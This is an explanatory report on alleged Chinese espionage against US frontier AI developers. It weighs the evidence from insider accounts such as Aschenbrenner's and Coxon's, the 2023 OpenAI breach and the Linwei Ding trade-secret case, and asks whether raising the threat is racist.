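# Chinese Espionage Against US Frontier AI Developers, and Whether Raising It Is Racist

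## What could be stolen, by whom, and what the dispute is about

Frontier developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best-known US-owned labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models and methods have great commercial value and growing national security value, so rival companies and foreign governments have reason to want them. US officials, security researchers and some of the labs' own staff have warned that China is already trying to take them. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese AI firms of stealing American trade secrets on an industrial scale. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’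 theft*.

Critics of warnings about Chinese espionage say the warnings cast suspicion on people because of where they or their parents come from, and some call the warnings racist. This accusation became widely known partly through a former OpenAI researcher's account of how the company reacted to a memo on its security.

The dispute is over how large the threat is, whether raising it is racist, and what developers and governments should do about it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A person can exaggerate a threat without prejudice or describe a real one in a prejudiced way, and even a large threat does not justify a measure that fails to reduce it.

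### What a frontier developer owns

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Someone who steals a copy can run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring, provided they have enough computing power and the model's architecture (the structure of the network, which an expert might infer from the weights). They also avoid the cost of training. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, studied how developers might protect weights and cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at under half a cent for about 750 words.

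At that price a small group could use a stolen model, but serving millions of people or running thousands of copies at once takes large numbers of advanced chips, and US export controls limit what China can buy. Some exporters evade the controls. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that a Houston businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of Nvidia processors. Hackers could also run a stolen model on computers they break into. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* describes suspected Chinese operators who installed a freely downloadable model on their victims' cloud computers.

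Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better or cheaper models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes among these network designs, ways of cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it cheaply. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method can therefore partly make up for a country's shortage of chips.

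Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. Someone who stole the technique before it was published would have gained no model, but could have made all their own models far more usable. To use a stolen method, the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers, or a buyer who has them. Some methods also lose their value within weeks because other researchers find the same thing or something better.

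Size also affects how easily a developer can detect a theft. Weights fill terabytes, so a developer has some chance of noticing them being copied out. But experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the attention mechanism, the central idea in today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

Source code lies between the two. A complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines, too much to memorise, but a thief who has the code doesn't have to turn an idea into a working program. Designs for chips and data centres are the hardest to use, since the thief must be able to manufacture the chips or assemble similar machines. Thieves still target them. The files that Linwei Ding, then a Google engineer, copied to a personal account reportedly covered the specifications of Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work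 as one supercomputer.

A login to an unreleased model is also worth stealing. The intruder needs no chips, because the model runs on the developer's machines, and could use it to find software flaws or collect its answers to train another model. The access lasts only until the developer notices and closes the account. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) describes a gang, which Google tracks as UNC6780, that already collects passwords to more ordinary AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

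### The routes in

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways to steal methods. Leaving aside break-ins and eavesdropping, most of them belong to one of these routes:

- An insider, meaning anyone with authorised access, passes material to an outside party. The outsider may recruit someone already on the staff or place a candidate of its own, and Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, include remote workers hired under false pretences.
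- An employee hands over material under threat. Extortion can work on a person who has no sympathy at all for the thief.
- Hackers enter the company's network through a software flaw or with a stolen password, then work their way towards the files they want.
- Attackers compromise a supplier. UNC6780, for instance, planted password-stealing code in free software packages that developers install as a matter of routine.
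- A rival sends a public model enormous numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. The weights never leave the developer's servers.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, who disagreed about many of the more exotic methods but broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) explains that an outsider must first get past the company's defences, whereas an insider already has valid credentials and knows where things are. An insider need not be senior to do harm; the same report cites a Chinese press account of an intern who allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. Staff can also leak secrets unintentionally, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count saying too much at conferences or over drinks among the main risks to algorithmic secrets.

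### Who might want it

The phrase "Chinese espionage" often covers several actors with different aims. One is China's intelligence services, which can wait years for a result and never need to show a profit. Google's analysts link China to a group they call UNC6508, which broke into North American research institutions from September 2023 onwards. Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair (2026), in *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*, found that the group searched victims' email for AI research, along with military strategy, foreign policy and medicine. Its known victims were mainly medical research bodies, and none was a frontier developer.

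Chinese companies may act on their own to save money or catch up with a competitor. The US agencies' September 2026 advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI as companies that had copied American models by using the models' answers, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies judged that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the copying. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that knowing about it is different from directing it, so the government may have allowed the copying without ordering it.

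Individuals steal for profit. Ding is the obvious example, though his case overlaps with theft to benefit a state. He founded an AI company in China while Google still employed him, which looks like private ambition. But he also applied to a Shanghai talent programme, promising that his product would help China match the international level in computing infrastructure, according to The Cipher Brief. Under US law, ordinary trade secret theft needs no foreign link, while economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent. Prosecutors charged Ding with both, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

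People with no connection to China also take companies' technology. Infosecurity Magazine reports that extortion gangs stole models, source code and research from companies in North America and Europe in the second quarter of 2026 and threatened to publish them. North Korea places IT workers in foreign companies under false identities. US competitors hire one another's staff, who may bring confidential information with them, and the TrojAI report cites Yahoo's lawsuit against one of its engineers alongside the Google case. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in February 2026, reports that Google's analysts had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced state-type groups, but had seen frequent attempts by private firms worldwide and by researchers to extract models' abilities. China's share of the total therefore has to be established from evidence.

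### Government, nationality and ancestry

Much of the dispute over racism comes from using "Chinese" to mean different things. "The Chinese government" means the state and ruling party of the People's Republic of China, including the intelligence services. "A Chinese national" is a citizen of the People's Republic, wherever they live. "A person of Chinese descent" is anyone of Chinese ancestry, including millions of US citizens, as well as people from Taiwan, Singapore and elsewhere who have never held a Chinese passport.

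A claim about the Chinese government does not carry over to Chinese nationals or to Americans of Chinese descent. For example, the claim that Chinese intelligence officers try to recruit staff at American labs could be true even if nearly every Chinese national at those labs is honest. It is also not evidence about the loyalty of an engineer from California whose grandparents came from Guangdong. The officers may try to recruit people of any background.

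People tend to confuse the share of spies who are Chinese nationals with the share of Chinese nationals who are spies. Suppose, to use invented figures, that American labs employed 2,000 Chinese nationals and that four employees were spying for Beijing, three of them Chinese nationals. Chinese nationals would then make up 75 per cent of the spies, but only 0.15 per cent of the Chinese nationals would be spies. Treating the first figure as the second would cast suspicion on 1,997 innocent people.

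A government may have more hold over its own citizens, particularly those with family at home, so the argument that nationality matters to security needs an answer on its merits. But that argument concerns citizenship and exposure to pressure, so it cannot justify suspecting people because of their ancestry. Similarly, proof that US prosecutors have treated Chinese American scientists unfairly would not be evidence that the Chinese government does not spy.

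### What the evidence can show

Current and former staff know how their companies really handle secrets, but they may have a grievance, and few have access to counter-intelligence information. A conviction is strong evidence about one defendant because the defence has had a chance to challenge the case, whereas an indictment contains only what prosecutors believe they can prove. Court records can't establish the rate of theft, because they cover only cases that were detected and that prosecutors chose to bring. A developer's usage records can reveal suspicious accounts and how many requests they made, but not whether an official in Beijing approved the activity.

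Reports of hacking depend on attribution, which usually works by comparison. Whitsell and colleagues attributed the research break-ins to UNC6508 with high confidence because they involved overlapping infrastructure, the same custom malware and similar targets. This evidence links the break-ins to one another. Linking the group to the Chinese state requires a further judgement, that the subjects it searched for match what Chinese state espionage has sought in the past. Press accounts can omit this distinction, as when CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that’s been lurking in networks undetected* simply counts UNC6508 among groups working at the Chinese government's behest.

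Security assessments estimate what an attacker could do, not what any attacker has done. Assessors may also have a financial interest in what they recommend. Gekker and colleagues disclose that three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, a security company that could gain customers from the recommendations, and that RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias.

All these kinds of evidence are incomplete because successful espionage tends to stay hidden. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and passing on a secret in conversation leaves no log. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), based on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, gives a median of 14 days between a break-in and its discovery, and 122 days for espionage. Some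 intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, while many companies delete their logs after 90, so a victim may find the intruder and still be unable to tell how they got in or what they took. These figures probably understate how long intrusions go undetected, since they leave out those that nobody has found yet.

If no theft comes to light, though, that makes a theft somewhat less likely, not more. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a spy service has stolen a certain model, and a 20 per cent chance that a theft would come to light within a year. If a year passes and none has come to light, the probability of theft falls to 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1), or about 44 per cent. Other assumptions of this kind would change the size of the drop but could not turn it into a rise. The result depends mostly on the starting figure of 50 per cent, which has to come from observable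 evidence such as known attempts, the attacker's skill, the state of the defences and thefts from similar targets.

Google analyst Patrick Whitsell told CyberScoop that the known victims of the group UNC6508 are probably only a fraction of the total, given how widely it searched and how long it went unnoticed. That is a fair inference, but it doesn't establish how small the fraction is or whether the unknown victims include any AI lab. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Weights have leaked, however, including those of one model, arguably two, that RAND counts as leading at the time. RAND cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

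A strong Chinese model is, by itself, weak evidence that anyone stole an American model's weights. When DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones on a reported training budget of $5.6 million, theft was one conceivable explanation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to others, including new methods and distillation. They also note that the $5.6 million covered only the final training run, while analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

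## What people inside the companies have said

The two best-known inside accounts come from former researchers. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner said from his own experience that OpenAI had weak security and had reprimanded him for complaining about it to the board. In October 2026, Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, estimated that China almost certainly had spies at both companies.

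### Aschenbrenner's memo and the HR warning

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024, and he gave his account of the dismissal in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of members of the leadership, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days the leadership made clear that it was very unhappy. He gathered that the board had been pressing the leadership about security.

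Human resources then gave Aschenbrenner an official warning. He said the HR person told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) was "racist" and "unconstructive".

By his own account, OpenAI warned him for sharing the memo with the board, though people who retell the story often say the warning was for racism. He said the word "racist" came from the HR person who dealt with him, and did not say that it appeared in the warning. He was also paraphrasing a conversation from months earlier, so the exact words may have been different.

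How to interpret the HR person's remark depends on its exact wording and on what the memo said. If the memo discussed only the Chinese state and the company's defences, then by Aschenbrenner's account the HR person treated a claim about a government as a claim about an ethnic group. If the memo also cast doubt on Chinese colleagues, HR may have been objecting to that. Nothing Aschenbrenner told Patel suggests that it did, but his is the only account of the conversation. Even if someone at OpenAI did call worrying about CCP espionage racist, that doesn't settle whether it is.

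### Why OpenAI dismissed him

Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told employees it had dismissed him for leaking. Before the dismissal, he said, a lawyer questioned him about his views on AI progress and security, whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had done in November 2023, when the board removed chief executive Sam Altman and then reinstated him. The company also searched his digital records and found that he had shared a document with three outside researchers.

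He described the document as early ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need. Before sharing it, he had removed a reference to a planned computing cluster, and he said staff often asked outsiders for comments in this way. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do anything a human brain can) by 2027 or 2028. He replied that OpenAI had already announced a four-year timetable for the superalignment project.

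By his account, OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming because he could not at first remember who he had sent the document to. Another complaint, he said, was that he had discussed policy with outsiders, including his view that AGI would become a government project.

He told Patel that the security memo was a major reason for his dismissal. When Patel pressed him, he said OpenAI had told him that it was dismissing him, and not just warning him, because he already had a warning over the memo. By this account, the alleged leak was the immediate reason for the dismissal, and the earlier warning made the penalty heavier. This is a narrower claim than saying OpenAI dismissed him for raising the threat from China, but it would still mean that he would have kept his job if he had not gone to the board.

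OpenAI denies even the narrower claim that it fired him for raising security concerns. It did not respond to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, but NDTV reported that the company told Business Insider that the issues he had raised internally and with the board were not the reasons for his dismissal. A month later, spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that OpenAI appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation". Bourgeois also disagreed with many of his later claims about OpenAI's work, according to the Times report, which The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

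None of these replies addresses the alleged remark about racism. This omission only weakly supports his account, since companies often refuse to discuss conversations with individual staff.

Other sources support parts of Aschenbrenner's account. The Times reported that he sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI acknowledged in its reply that he had raised concerns. He is the only source for the HR person's words, the leadership's anger, the contents of the shared document and the explanation he received at his dismissal. He said that a few dozen former colleagues thought the dismissal "insane", but they were reacting to his account of it.

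He had reasons to tell the story in a way that suited him. He had lost his job, and on the day the interview came out he published a series of essays on AGI and the contest with China. He was also starting an investment firm to bet on the same forecast. The firm became very large. Its assets were still $10 billion after losses in July 2026, according to a Bloomberg report linked in Shapira (2026), *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*. But he wrote the memo while still at OpenAI, so the firm is a poor explanation for why he first raised the issue.

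Other details make him more believable. He turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because he did not want to sign the agreement that came with it. He also volunteered that he had been undiplomatic and probably annoying about security, and that he had refused to sign the staff letter written during the November 2023 crisis. These admissions suggest some candour, but they also point to other reasons OpenAI may have wanted him gone.

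As an employee, he could see how managers responded when he asked for better security. He said they called it their first priority but would not commit serious resources or accept inconvenience for it. He was less able to judge how well OpenAI's defences would hold up against a foreign intelligence service, and he does not identify a Chinese spy or theft in his account of the memo.

His account would be fairly easy to check. The memo, the written warning and any notes from the dismissal meeting would settle most of it. The board members who received the memo could say what it contained and what they did about it. The best evidence about the remark on racism would be a note made at the time or a statement from the HR person.

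### The 2023 breach

In July 2024 the New York Times revealed that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. Two people familiar with the incident, who spoke anonymously, said the hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker therefore obtained algorithmic secrets, or at least staff conversation about them. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and there is no sign that the theft included weights.

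OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. As far as they knew, the hacker was a private person without ties to any foreign state, so they did not treat the breach as a threat to national security.

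They may well have been right, but the FBI could have looked for ties by comparing the intrusion with others that OpenAI knew nothing about. A private hacker can also sell what he takes. The public evidence shows a theft from a frontier developer but doesn't establish that any state was linked to it, so it would be wrong to count it as Chinese espionage.

The Times treats this breach as the incident that Aschenbrenner alluded to on the podcast, but the dates fit badly. He said he wrote his memo a few weeks before the incident, so he would have to have been at OpenAI and writing about its security by early 2023. Patel introduced him as a member of the original superalignment team who arrived when it had just started, and OpenAI did not announce that team until July 2023. He could have joined some months before the announcement, so the dates alone do not rule out the match.

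The published transcript gives another reason for doubt. The words "major security incident" once linked to an item that, according to a footnote, was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The footnote does not identify the item or the incident he did mean. He was more likely talking about a later event that OpenAI has not disclosed, although the Times may have had sources who connected the incident he meant to the earlier break-in. If there was a later event, nothing public shows who was behind it. If the Times is right, he went to the board about China after a break-in that the executives attributed to a private individual.

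The Times reported that some other employees shared his concern. After learning of the breach, they feared that China or another adversary could steal OpenAI's technology, and questioned how seriously the company took security. The newspaper disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright, a possible source of bias, but the details it published are specific enough for the company to contest.

By the time the story appeared, OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, was willing to discuss the subject openly. When the Times asked him about hiring from abroad, he said the company needed the best minds, which "comes with some risks, and we need to figure those out". OpenAI had also appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board. These facts make it unlikely that OpenAI had a settled policy of treating the subject as racist in mid-2024, though they don't show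 what an HR employee said in 2023.

### Coxon's "90%"

Jacob Coxon, a British researcher, joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on models including GPT-4o and moved to Anthropic in 2026, according to the Japanese technology site ASCII's *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ* (2026). At both companies he worked on pretraining, when a model learns from very large amounts of data. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, accusing both companies of racing recklessly towards superintelligence. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

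A month later, Coxon said on a podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Patrick Bet-David that China already had spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. Asked how sure he was, Coxon answered "90%" and called it almost certain. According to the fullest account of the interview, Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026), he said that people inside the companies talk about it, sometimes as a joke, but that he considered it serious.

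Coxon would not name anyone. When Bet-David brought up Mark Chen, an Asian American executive at OpenAI, Coxon said he did not think Chen was a spy. He rejected stereotyping people for being Chinese and said he did not want a "witch hunt". He wanted the companies to vet staff more thoroughly, but said he was no expert in security procedures and did not specify what the checks should be.

Press accounts differ on whether he advocated hiring restrictions or predicted them. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* lists potentially restrictive hiring rules among the things he advocates. In Infobae's account, he predicted a ban on hiring Chinese citizens and called it a little sad because they were his friends.

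Coxon offered no evidence for the claim, according to *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 relaying a report from the South China Morning Post. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, responded on social media that the claim seemed really irresponsible. One reason to agree with Triolo is that accusing unnamed people can cast suspicion on all of Coxon's Chinese former colleagues, and none of them can clear themselves. Coxon's refusal to name anyone spared individuals a baseless accusation but could not prevent suspicion of the whole group.

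Press coverage probably added to it. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* opens by saying that almost 40 per cent of employees at American AI labs are Chinese. Further down, the article gives a different figure from the think tank MacroPolo, which found that researchers from China made up 38 per cent of the top AI specialists working in the United States. That figure covers an elite group across the whole country, not the staff of two companies, and neither figure is evidence about spying.

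Someone could arrive at Coxon's figure of 90 per cent without having seen any evidence of spying, and while believing that almost all their colleagues were honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each company has 5,000 employees and that each employee, whatever their nationality, independently has a 1 in 1,600 chance of secretly working for Chinese intelligence. The probability that a given company has at least one spy is then 1 − (1 − 1/1,600)^5,000, or about 96 per cent, and the probability that both companies do is about 91 per cent.

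The answer depends almost entirely on the assumed rate. If the chance is 1 in 16,000, the probability that both companies have a spy drops to about 7 per cent. Nobody has published a reliable rate for AI labs, and a researcher who works on pretraining has no special way of knowing it. The calculation also doesn't show what the spies could access, since Coxon's statement would be true whether they worked in sales or had access to the weights.

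He could speak with more authority about vetting because he had been through hiring at both companies. He said that they did not run background checks on people working on what could be a superweapon. NDTV gives a milder version, in which the labs do minimal vetting. He would know what checks he had gone through, but might not know about monitoring that the companies kept from staff. The jokes he mentioned are evidence that employees find infiltration plausible, but they would be better evidence of infiltration itself if the people telling them knew of a particular case.

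The claim also supports the policy Coxon wants. In resignation posts quoted in The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), he suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models. The claim weakens the usual objection to a ban, that China would overtake the United States, because racing ahead gains the United States little if Chinese spies can take any American advance. Coxon told Bet-David that slowing the American labs would slow China too. But people who want the labs to go faster with better security can use the claim equally well, so its convenience for him is only a reason for caution. Some X users suspected that his resignation was part of an organised publicity campaign, but ASCII found no independent evidence that any political group or funder was behind it.

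### Similar claims from outside the labs

Others had said much the same before Coxon. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report on the security of frontier AI research, went further than he did, describing all the American frontier labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". Alexandr Wang and Joshua Steinman made similar claims that year.

Wang founded Scale AI, which supplied training data to leading labs, and later became head of AI at Meta. He would have known a good deal about how the labs worked with their suppliers. Scale also sold services to the US military, so it stood to gain if the government saw AI as a contest with China. Steinman handled cyber policy at the National Security Council during Donald Trump's first term and would have seen intelligence about Chinese hacking in general. He left government in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT came out, so anything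 he knew about the labs' later troubles must have come from outside that job. He later co-founded a cybersecurity company. Neither man's career can replace evidence about a particular lab.

Several people making the same claim would be strong evidence if each had learned it independently, but they may not have. Aschenbrenner's interview and essays circulated widely among people who work on AI, *America's Superintelligence Project* discusses him, and Coxon was working at OpenAI when the story of the HR warning broke. Some of the later confidence may come from people repeating the same suspicion.

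A company's security team could support the claim without identifying anyone. It could report how many employees it had investigated for undisclosed foreign ties, how many cases it had confirmed, and what the employees in those cases could access. A former employee could describe a specific incident, including the date and the files involved, so that a journalist could check the account against a second source. The strongest public corroboration would be a criminal case in which prosecutors had to prove what a named employee took and for whom.

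## What court cases and official investigations have established

In one case, prosecutors proved at trial that Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, stole the company's trade secrets. The jury also found that he meant to benefit the Chinese government, but in August 2026 the judge overturned that part of the verdict for lack of evidence. Two other cases that made headlines in autumn 2026 have not gone to trial. A Saudi engineer at OpenAI is awaiting trial over a hidden recorder, and unnamed officials have alleged that a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive worked for Chinese intelligence.

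### How Ding copied Google's files

Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which replaced narrower earlier charges, describes his job as developing software that made graphics chips run efficiently in Google's AI data centres. This work gave him authorised access to confidential designs for those data centres.

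In May 2022 he began copying the contents of files into the Apple Notes application on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored certain transfers from its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection, and he continued for about a year. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents, or roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. They claimed 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). These covered a specialised network card as well as the AI chips and the supercomputer software. The charges did not mention model weights.

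About three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer. The job paid about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. In November 2023 he sent colleagues at Zhisuan a document that cited their experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

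Google caught Ding only when he uploaded more files on 2 December 2023, this time from China. He told a company investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he did not mention the files he had taken earlier. On three days that month, Ding had a colleague scan his badge at the entrance to his Google building so that he would seem to be working there while he was in China.

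Ding then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google learned a few days later that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. Google locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

Prosecutors drew most of their evidence of a link between Ding and the Chinese state from the last months of the events in the case. In December 2023 Ding applied to the Shanghai talent programme, one of several state-sponsored schemes that offer money or laboratory space to people who bring knowledge from abroad. A Zhisuan memo from the same month shows that the company hoped to sell to government agencies and universities. In a presentation for investors, Ding had also quoted national policies encouraging AI development.

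### The verdict, and why the judge overturned half of it

When agents arrested Ding in March 2024, the US Department of Justice charged him only with trade secret theft and said he had been working to enrich himself and two Chinese companies. It added seven counts of economic espionage in February 2025, one for each category of secret.

At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the files were not legally trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google labelled confidential material inconsistently. They also said that Ding had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. The jury deliberated for three hours and on 29 January 2026 found him guilty on all 14 counts.

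Former Google engineer Ding's conviction for economic espionage does not establish that he acted for the Chinese government. Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the offence requires no sponsorship or coordination by a foreign government, Courthouse News Service reported. Intending or knowing that the state will benefit is enough, so the jury could convict Ding even if he had acted entirely on his own initiative and no Chinese official had seen the secrets. The FBI's assistant director for counter-intelligence claimed more than the jury had decided by saying, in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

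The evidence did not meet even this lower requirement. Prosecutors had told the jury that the theft took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but Ding approached the Chinese state the following autumn and winter. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors answered that Ding could have planned from the start to work with state bodies. They also argued that his download of the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria replied that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

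Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage on 20 August. His order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), describes gaps in the evidence as well as a problem that Ding's lawyer had said prosecutors could have fixed at trial with a few sentences. Nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that he meant to give secrets to anyone in it. The evidence from late 2023 suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

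The trade secret convictions stand. Chhabria refused in June to overturn them, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, as Atkins reported in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (2026), and the defence asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year less a day and called his conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution.

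Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. If the appeals court decides that a reasonable jury could have found economic espionage on this evidence, it can restore the original verdict without a new trial.

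On 19 October, before the appeals were decided, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan for knowingly engaging in or benefiting from trade secret theft, and on the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three related companies for financing Zhisuan. Officials can make such a finding without a trial, so it adds little to the evidence heard in court. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). The indictment describes a signed agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 per cent of Zhisuan in return for capital. The denial and the indictment could both be true if the affiliate never paid, or if MiraclePlus does not count an affiliate's investment as its own. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

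Ding's case is good evidence that one trusted engineer could copy valuable secrets from a leading developer for a year before the company noticed. It is poor evidence that Chinese intelligence recruits or places such people, because the indictment and Reuters both describe approaches from a company. His first upload came before the first email from Rongshu that the indictment mentions. But Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), citing prosecutors, says a Chinese company was already courting him when the thefts began.

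The acquittal does not prove that Ding did not intend to help the state. Prosecutors had to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas an intelligence analyst might only ask what is more likely than not. By late 2023 he clearly wanted state customers and state money, but there is no comparable public evidence that the state was directing him.

### How few cases there are, and how prosecutors choose them

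The FBI described Ding's January conviction as the first on AI-related economic espionage charges. Those counts no longer stand, so there may now be no conviction on such charges.

AI companies' secrets also go to American rivals. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer in Google's self-driving car programme, stole trade secrets as he left for Uber and received 18 months in prison, according to Rosenblatt's *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google* (2020). His sentence was longer than Ding's. The judge called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen, according to the US Department of Justice. Driverless cars are a different branch of AI from the models that frontier developers train, but here too an insider took files on the way to his next job.

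Cases from the neighbouring chip industry show how hard it can be to prove a link to a foreign state. The US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison* (2022) describes an engineer who took trade secrets from a US chip company and consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up. He pleaded guilty to trade secret theft. In another case, prosecutors charged Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned chipmaker, with economic espionage. A judge acquitted it after a non-jury trial, according to Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*.

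The prosecution of Pangang Group also failed, even though the company is owned by the Chinese state. Prosecutors accused it of obtaining DuPont's secret process for making a white pigment. In July 2026, a week into the trial, they permanently dropped the case without explaining why, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). A court had already convicted Walter Liew, the California engineer accused of supplying the process, and sentenced him to 15 years in prison, so the dismissal does not mean that no theft occurred. Prosecutors alleged that Liew had contracts worth about $28 million with the Pangang companies, but they had nothing comparable to connect Ding with the Chinese government.

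These well-known cases are not a complete count or a random sample. A company must first detect a theft and choose to report it. Google cooperated in the Ding case, while OpenAI did not tell the FBI about its 2023 breach. Prosecutors then decide whether to charge. David Ryan, a lawyer quoted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ's Midtrial Dismissal* (2026), said officials vet economic espionage cases heavily at every stage. Weak cases should therefore tend to drop out early, which makes the failures in court more surprising.

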